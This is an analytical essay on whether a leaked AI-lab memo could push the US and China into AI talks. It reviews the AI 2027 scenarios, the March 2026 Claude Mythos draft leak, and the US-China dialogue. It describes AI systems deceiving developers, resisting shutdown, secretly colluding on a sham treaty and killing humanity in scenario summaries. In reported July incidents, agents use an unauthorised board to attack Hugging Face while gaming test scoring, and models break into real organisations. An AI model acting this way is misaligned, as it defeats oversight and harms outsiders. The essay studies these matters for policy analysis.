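China's presence at the October summits is therefore weak evidence that the leak changed its mind. A country that is behind gains from a pause whether or not it believes the memo, and China's propaganda bots treat the scandal as a chance to hurt the leader in AI. In the summary, the AI Futures Project expects other countries to push for a deal because the leading country would otherwise gain a decisive advantage.

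The leak mainly affects the government it exposes. It changes what Congress, voters and allies demand of Washington, and it leads the White House to take more control of OpenBrain. In the scenario, Beijing is willing to negotiate and Washington is not, so that pressure could still produce talks. The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on how the committee votes on Agent-4.

### Two endings, two treaties

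In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader understands that America could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have "genuinely scared" him with their argument that AI is misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

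Within weeks of the leak in *AI 2027*, China's leader is frightened of misalignment and the American public wants talks. This is the scenario's best evidence that a leaked laboratory document could bring a rival to negotiate. *AI 2027* never says that the Chinese researchers relied on the memo, though they could hardly have ignored it. But the leader's fear of defeat would also explain his offer to negotiate, which fails because Washington refuses it.

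The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, after both have built vast arsenals with the help of AI. The leak plays no part in it. The two countries' AI systems propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations. Both systems are misaligned and have secretly agreed to cooperate, so the treaty is a sham, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

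In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fears. The leak clearly affects this vote, since the memo created much of that pressure. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The American president then transfers most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent.

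The slowdown does not lead to a treaty either. By December China fears that America's advantage in computing will become insurmountable. It wants both countries to slow down and considers war if it cannot get this. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to check compliance, but neither government trusts them enough, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in. The two governments agree on nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls.

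China's response to the American discovery is also discouraging. In this part of the story, China learns of the danger and worries, but doesn't stop development. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault. But it can't slow down without falling further behind, so the Chinese leadership settles for an untested remedy that is supposed to take little time.

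At a summit in June 2028 the Americans tell the Chinese directly that DeepCent's new model is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers. The tests find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that the model sabotaged them, and the conversation gets no further. Moscow and Washington had a similar argument over Sverdlovsk, where the accused government held the autopsy records.

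The treaty follows in July. DeepCent's model secretly offers to betray China to the American system in exchange for resources in space, and the two AIs draft a public agreement to cover their private one. AI 2027 gives three reasons why the human governments accept it: the AIs argue convincingly that both sides can verify the treaty, leaders are uneasy about the pace of change, and the public wants a deal. The leak helped turn American opinion against AI, so it may have contributed to the public's desire for a deal. But nine months have passed since the leak, and the job losses and military build-up in that time would have alarmed the public anyway.

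### The same memo in another scenario

Few other scenarios appear to depend on a leaked document. The clearest example is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which a researcher on the MATS training programme wrote with the group's help. It is a variation on *AI 2027* and borrows its Agent-4 memo, so it adds no independent support for the idea. Its two main changes are that three American companies are only a month apart and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

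On 10 October 2027, a whistleblower again leaks the memo to the New York Times. Americans are more willing to act on it this time because, a few months earlier, another company's AI removed a safety check from hospital software and caused four deaths. The leak gives OpenBrain's two rivals the final push to merge. The president then orders OpenBrain's system and the merged company's system to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but officials judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president has it shut down.

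For the first time, Washington seriously considers a joint pause with China and funds work on technology to verify one. This is the closest the scenario comes to supporting the claim that a leak leads to talks, and again it is the exposed government that changes its policy. The Chinese leadership reads the published test report and suspects that the Americans condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve their ambitions. DeepCent's own AI, secretly allied with Agent-4, encourages this suspicion. DeepCent still freezes its stolen copies of Agent-4 as a precaution.

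Much more happens before anyone signs a treaty. Agent-4 spreads its own weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI development could justify a nuclear response. The AIs then reach a deal and draft the treaty, which governments sign by the end of December.

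The leak starts part of this sequence, but the threats of war and the AIs' bargain explain the treaty far better. In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo called the rush from upheaval to grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises are some evidence of how informed players behave under pressure, though players do not risk losing an election or a war.

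### How the authors now think talks might begin

The AI Futures Project published its next major scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The scenario recommends its "Plan A" but does not predict that governments will follow it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains how the agreement starts. Several "Mythos moments" convince Washington that it is losing control. The phrase alludes to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a real model that was the subject of a leak in March 2026. An American president then proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. The Chinese government has similar worries about safety and social disruption, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it.

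As in *AI 2027*, China is willing to negotiate and Washington has the difficult decision, but a series of shocks replaces the single memo. Neither government has to trust the other, because inspectors from both countries would track the supply of AI chips and audit the data centres that use them. Alexander reports an estimate that the inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, so a sudden scandal could create demand for a treaty before anyone could verify compliance.

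Critics doubt the political part of the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy needs. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and will connect them only if they already believe in a race to superintelligence. If so, a frightening leaked memo might lead Congress to punish the company, or even take it over, without anyone considering talks with Beijing.

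The authors put the probability of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo recorded that July. Friedman gives the range as 3 to 15 per cent.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China's. His model for the talks is the cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, when officials stayed in constant contact despite mutual suspicion and while the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

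Some arguments for a treaty do not rely on a scandal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a complete draft text, argues that the dangers of racing to build superintelligence outweigh the drawbacks of an agreement. One drawback is that inspections could leak sensitive information. Kokotajlo wants governments to protect whistleblowers, and lists this among the smaller measures they could take now, along with tracking chips and limiting the computing power companies use for research.

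## A real leak: the Claude Mythos draft of March 2026 and the US-China talks on AI

In March 2026 a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a powerful new model from the American AI company Anthropic, became public by accident. Less than two months later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The draft described what the model could do, whereas the memo in *AI 2027* comes from a whistleblower and describes a model that works against its makers.

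### Drafts in an open file store

On the evening of 26 March the American business magazine Fortune published two articles about the files. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explained how they had been exposed. Anthropic kept its website material, including unpublished drafts, in a central store that anyone could query without a login. The publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to change it for some files. Roy Paz, of the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at Cambridge, each found the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files, most of which seemed to be discarded images and logos. A few looked private, such as the plans for a retreat for European chief executives.

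Nolan (2026) described the draft in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic had written that it had finished training Mythos, and that the model scored far higher than its previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected other models to follow that could find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them, so it planned to give Mythos first to organisations that would use it to strengthen their own software. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

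Fortune told Anthropic about the open data store that Thursday, and the company closed it. A spokesperson blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that did not involve customer data or the company's core systems. The company also confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. It called the model "a step change" and said it was being deliberate about the release because of the model's abilities.

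The draft was marketing copy, already laid out as a web page with headings and a publication date. A company that warns about its own product's power is also advertising that power, and Fortune's readers had only Anthropic's word for the comparison with its rivals. The plan for a restricted release makes the warning more credible, because holding back a product reduces sales. But Anthropic had meant to publish the warning itself, so the leak did not expose a danger the company was hiding from the public.

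### What the leak told Beijing

Much of the danger was already public. In February OpenAI had rated one of its models "high capability" in cybersecurity for the first time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find previously unknown flaws in working software, and the company had acknowledged that attackers as well as defenders could use this ability. Anthropic had also disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Some people working for the Chinese state therefore had direct experience of what an earlier Claude could do.

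The leak added the name of the next model, the company's claim that it was well ahead of its rivals, and an early warning of its release. It is not known what Chinese intelligence already had. Anyone who knew how to query the store could have read the draft before Fortune did, but there is no evidence that a government did.

The early warning was soon out of date, because in April Anthropic announced Mythos and kept it from general release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Chinese officials could then read the company's own account of the model, which makes any effect of the leaked draft very hard to separate from the effect of the announcement.

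### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments had talked about AI before. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official discussions when they met in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The contacts produced little after that.

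The next opportunity was Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Trump had said in October 2025, five months before the leak, that he would go to China, after meeting Xi in South Korea. During the visit Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed the following Tuesday that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

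The best evidence that Mythos influenced this agreement is circumstantial. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, which draws on AFP's reporting, presents Mythos as part of the background to the summit. Analysts had said beforehand that both leaders worried about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and new biological weapons designed with AI. Bessent's concern about non-state actors is also consistent with Mythos's influence, since its maker was keeping the model away from hackers. But the article quotes no Chinese official about Mythos. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, expected the two sides to compare experiences of AI's effects on society, including youth employment, which has little to do with a model that finds software flaws.

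The summit took place amid sharp disputes over technology. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a company with Chinese founders that made an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself). Sun thought the AI talks would have a better atmosphere if they left out American export controls on advanced chips.

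### The incidents of July

Over the summer American laboratories disclosed an incident closer to the fear in the *AI 2027* memo. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reported that someone had attacked it. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

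On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them a version of Mythos, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, reported that some of these tests dated back to April.

Unlike the March leak, these disclosures concerned harm that had already happened, and the companies admitted responsibility, so foreign governments did not have to decide whether to believe a leaked draft. They also showed, as the leak had not, that an AI system could attack an outside organisation without anyone ordering it to. If that organisation were in another country, its government might reasonably mistake the intrusion for an act of the state where the system was built.

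Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that an AI hotline could help in cases like the OpenAI attacks, because it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would otherwise convince the other that it had not launched a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and says that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government data portal.

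### A dialogue with two names

By early September, reporters expected an AI dialogue within weeks. When one asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, about it on 7 September, she said only that the two sides were in contact on AI, according to Shao and Feng's report for Xinhua, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (2026).

Meanwhile several heads of AI companies had begun calling for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it. Trump dismissed the idea the next day. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he accepted that governments "can put guardrails" on the technology, but said "negative forces" were exaggerating risks that might never happen.

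The American and Chinese trade teams then discussed AI at their consultations before the next summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), counted this as the first session of the new AI dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade negotiations, co-chaired it.

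Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published what they had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account. The White House said the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a communication channel for SI incidents and hold the next exchange by November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same arrangements but called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents.

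The difference in names came from Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". When asked about this, the Chinese ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept writing "AI". Neither government has suggested that the new name changes what the talks cover.

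As soon as Xi had left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its work with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

Chinese officials did not offer to slow down either. In remarks that Xinhua published in Japanese, Guo said on 28 September that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to play a central part in governing AI. He described the talks as a way to help AI develop for everyone's benefit. Beijing's support for a larger UN role might in principle restrain the United States, but it would not require China to give up anything in the meantime.

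### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump's next meeting with Xi was due in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent set out American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had told CBS that he did not mind guardrails, but that regulation must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The Indian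 Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he claimed China had no such restrictions, although Beijing does regulate AI services that companies offer to the public.

Two days before the summit opened, Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules limited Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The rules followed a New York Times report that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had been close to a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company or national secrets, and Beijing called the accusations groundless. Huang resigned before the presidents met. The report of a suspected leak of secrets to China added to the pressure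 for restrictions, though the officials who wanted tighter controls had been arguing for them inside the administration.

The two presidents met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel by name. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

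Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

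VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the military agreement in a written statement. Xinhua's general phrase about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but less specific. The agreement extends the one that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 from nuclear weapons to other major operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the principle but warned that commanders under pressure might follow a machine's recommendations unless their governments defined which decisions people had to make. Someone who approved a machine's target list in a few seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording.

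At the same APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. According to United Daily News, the AI teams had arranged their next session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether they met. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

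### What neither side has promised

The September agreement obliges the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, but it does not commit either of them to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the same about the dialogue Bessent described. The two governments have not announced any limits on the size or abilities of models, any inspections, or any verification of what each says about its own laboratories. Bessent spoke of comparing methods for testing models, which a government could do without showing the other its results.

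The incident channel is still mostly a plan. The White House gave no date for opening it. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" might mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

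It is harder to decide whether a laboratory's private discovery would count as an incident. Suppose an American company found evidence that its most advanced model was deceiving its developers, but the model had not yet attacked anyone. A narrow definition would let Washington keep this from Beijing, while a broad one would require it to tell its main competitor about a weakness in its leading laboratory, which Trump's remarks in September suggest he would refuse to do. Soviet and Russian officials faced a similar choice when Western governments asked about Sverdlovsk and the military laboratories, and they disclosed as little as they could.

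### Did the leak bring the two governments together?

Judged by the four questions applied to the earlier cases, the leak played a small part at most in the US-China talks. The question of what Beijing already knew is the hardest to answer, because nobody outside the Chinese government can say what its intelligence services had learned about Mythos. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published so much about their models' hacking abilities that Chinese officials are very unlikely to have first learned of the danger from the draft.

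A specific act that used the leaked information would be better evidence, but there is no sign of one. After the Natanz press conference, the head of the IAEA could ask his Iranian counterpart about the plants that the press had described. The American and Chinese statements that reporters quoted from the three summits of 2026 contain no comparable reference to the Mythos draft. Any effect of the leak alone would be easiest to see between 26 March and Anthropic's announcement in April. A Chinese enquiry to Washington or an American offer of talks in those weeks would be strong evidence, but the published accounts of the talks mention neither.

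The July incidents are more likely to have influenced the agreement. They cannot explain the decision to start a dialogue, which Trump and Xi had made in May. But the channel for incidents first appeared in the September agreement, two months after the laboratories had reported the kind of incidents it might handle. This link is still an inference from timing and subject matter, because Bessent described the channel's purpose but did not say what had prompted it.

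Trade explains the talks better than either set of disclosures does. The presidents had planned to meet regardless of events at Anthropic, and a summit needs results that both sides can announce. The same officials ran the trade and AI talks. In September the two governments announced the AI agreement alongside a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. China also wanted to slow American export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said stopping the "spiral" of controls was very important for Beijing, and that Trump was Xi's best option. The agreement to exchange views on AI required little of either government and gave both another reason to describe their relations as stable.

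Participants have so far said little about the talks. Bessent has said the most, but he negotiated the agreement and has an interest in presenting it as an achievement. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, offered a different explanation, that Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. If he is right, the reports of a powerful new American model may have helped bring about the talks by reassuring Washington as well as worrying Beijing. Chan nevertheless thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

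If someone had set the files to private, Anthropic would very probably still have announced Mythos before long, because the draft already had a publication date and the company was testing the model with customers. Trump would still have gone to Beijing with tariffs and chips to discuss. The leak might have affected the summit indirectly by hurrying the announcement.

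## The argument that a leak would bring a rival to talks, premise by premise

In *AI 2027*, foreign governments demand a pause within weeks of the leak. Outside a story, a good deal would have to go right between a leaked memo and a useful agreement. The argument rests on six premises:

1. The document gets out, and the rival government believes it.
2. It tells the rival something that its own intelligence services had missed.
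3. The rival sees a danger to itself, and not just a scandal or an opportunity.
4. The rival would rather talk than race ahead, steal the system or attack the laboratory.
5. The other government answers.
6. The talks produce something that each side can check.

The scenarios put the laboratory in America and the rival government in Beijing, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns that arrangement.

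### Whose mind would have to change

In most of the weapons cases, a government was hiding its own programme, and the governments that found out pressed it to stop. Bush and Thatcher already objected to Soviet germ weapons. Pasechnik gave them a list of institutes to ask about, and Moscow had to give way.

The AI claim reverses these roles. The secret would belong to a private company that had not intended the danger. China, after learning it, would have to become willing to restrict its own laboratories because something had gone wrong in an American one. The equivalent would have been Washington offering to limit its own vaccine plants after hearing about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

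Gordievsky's reports of Soviet fear are the nearest precedent, because any effect they had was on Reagan, who received them. But Reagan had to change only his tone, while China would have to give up far more to pause AI development.

There is also no AI treaty that anyone could have broken. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which calls for safe AI and international cooperation, and in 2024 their presidents agreed to keep AI away from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither text forbids a company from building a model that deceives its makers. Beijing could complain, but it could not cite a broken promise, and no agency has the standing that the IAEA had when ElBaradei asked Iran about Natanz. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers, Beijing could complain of ordinary computer crime, but that is a much narrower subject.

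The difference helps the AI claim in one respect. Soviet officials denied their programme partly because admitting it would have disgraced the state. An American president would only have to admit that a company had lost control of its product, and could even claim credit for stepping in.

| Case | What informed governments already knew | Duty broken | Leverage | Change of leadership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
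| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Satellite and signals evidence that analysts had not connected | BWC, alleged | Very little | None until Yeltsin | Twelve years of denial, then an admission |
| Gordievsky, 1983 | Officials doubted that Soviet fear was genuine | None | Not needed | None before Reagan's speech | Probably reinforced a planned turn to dialogue |
| Vanunu, 1986 | That Israel had the bomb | None under the NPT | American arms sales, which Washington did not use | Scheduled handover in Israel, same policy | No talks, except Norway's over heavy water |
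| Pasechnik, 1989 | Strong suspicion, little detail | BWC | Threat of publicity; Moscow's wish for good relations | None until late 1991 | Visits to four institutes, continued denial |
| Trilateral Statement, 1992 | Pasechnik's account and newer defector information | BWC | Good relations and possibly aid | Yeltsin replaced Gorbachev | Admission; visits to civilian sites only |
| Kamel, 1995 | Inspectors had uncovered much of the programme | Security Council orders | Sanctions, with inspectors in place | None | New admissions within two weeks |
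| Curveball, 1999–2003 | Long-standing suspicion | Security Council orders, alleged | Inspectors and an army | None before the war | War, on a false report |
| Natanz, 2002 | Washington knew the site and its probable purpose | Undeclared uranium work elsewhere | IAEA deadline, threat of sanctions, fear of attack | None until 2005 | Two agreements and a temporary suspension |
| Mythos draft, 2026 | That AI models could hack | None | Trade and chip controls | None | No traceable effect on the talks |

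Exposed governments made their clearest concessions when they had broken a duty and other governments could put pressure on them. Curveball's case shows that these conditions do not guarantee talks, because a government that receives a defector's claims may respond with military force instead. The nine cases are also too few to give a success rate, and they are not a representative sample because they are all well known.

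### Getting the document out and having it believed

Senior people at the laboratories already speak openly about their fears. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his posts on X, which said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of this above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said that current models pose no threat of extinction, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

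Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. His posts were therefore an insider's warning and did not reveal a hidden event. A leaked memo could add the evidence he did not offer, such as which model misbehaved, in which test and how badly.

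Suspicious readers ask what a whistleblower stands to gain. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI too, so raising their value is an unlikely motive for his posts.

Company executives face a harder version of this question. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay calling for slower AI development, and Chinese state media called it a commercial manoeuvre. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reprinted an article from Global Times, a state tabloid, that quoted Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu said technology companies had strong short-term incentives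 to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. China Daily, another state newspaper, said the American companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

Amodei's essay was easy for his critics to attack. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. Amodei predicted that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". A leaked memo written for colleagues would contain no such request, so Beijing would find it harder to dismiss as advertising. But Chinese officials might suspect that Washington had planted it to frighten them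 into slowing down.

A newspaper could fairly easily confirm that a leaked memo was genuine by asking the company, as Fortune did with the Mythos draft. Checking the memo's claims would be much harder. Physicists who had never seen Dimona could check Vanunu's figures by calculation, but a memo about deceptive behaviour would describe tests on one model, which only its owner could repeat. Chinese researchers could, however, run the same kind of test on their own models. If they found similar behaviour, they would have a reason to believe the memo even if they trusted no American.

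The law does little to encourage such a leak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

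California has since passed a law that gives AI employees some protection, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness or an "AI violation", which would include a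 company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. That partly answers the complaint in the 2024 letter.

Both measures favour reports to officials or managers, and neither aims to protect someone who hands a confidential memo to a newspaper. If they work well, they may make a public leak less likely by giving worried employees another way to report their concerns. The secret would then reach the American government first, which could decide whether to tell Beijing.

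### Telling the rival something new

Coxon told a podcast host that Chinese spies were already inside OpenAI and Anthropic and, when pressed, said he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He knows how loosely the laboratories vet their staff, but he was not a counter-intelligence officer and named no spy. His guess is plausible but weak evidence about any particular secret.

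The companies also publish much of their own bad news, including the July break-ins. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had deliberately left safeguards switched off for the test behind the Hugging Face attack. A Chinese official who followed the news that summer would have learned from a memo about a disobedient model only that the problem had got worse.

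Those disclosures all concerned attacks on outsiders, who might have noticed them anyway. If a researcher finds signs of deception in a model's internal activity, no victim or damaged server would reveal it, and perhaps a dozen colleagues hear about it. A spy who copies the model's weights may never see the researcher's notes. Such a finding is probably the best example of something a laboratory could know and a foreign intelligence service could miss.

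The argument could hold even if the leak contained nothing new to the rival. Publicity let ElBaradei ask about Natanz, which Washington already knew about. A published memo would similarly let Chinese diplomats raise a problem that their spies had already reported. But Iran had to answer to the IAEA's board, whereas nobody could oblige China to respond to an American company's memo. China's leaders also face no independent press or opposition party that would ask why they had done nothing.

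### Seeing a danger to itself

Chinese leaders have warned about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar remarks. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

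MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to choose encouraging quotations. Most of them come from speeches to international audiences, where a speaker risks little by calling for cooperation. But similar language appears in a technical document for use in China, an updated AI safety framework that an official standards body published on 14 September 2026. The framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework called for vigilance about whether the technology might develop faster than people could foresee or control. Amodei had made the same point two days earlier in the essay that Chinese newspapers were attacking.

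The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described the danger differently in an essay posted on 13 September. He worried most about "hostile forces" using AI to spread political rumours and divide society, and about foreign intelligence agencies using it to collect Chinese data. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* concludes that he saw AI risk mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a strategic industry, with security as a "baseline requirement". An official who thinks this way might read an American memo about a deceptive model as news about a weapon in unreliable hands.

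Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast after Xi's visit to Washington in September that she thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Chinese leaders could fully believe a leaked memo and conclude that American companies should slow down.

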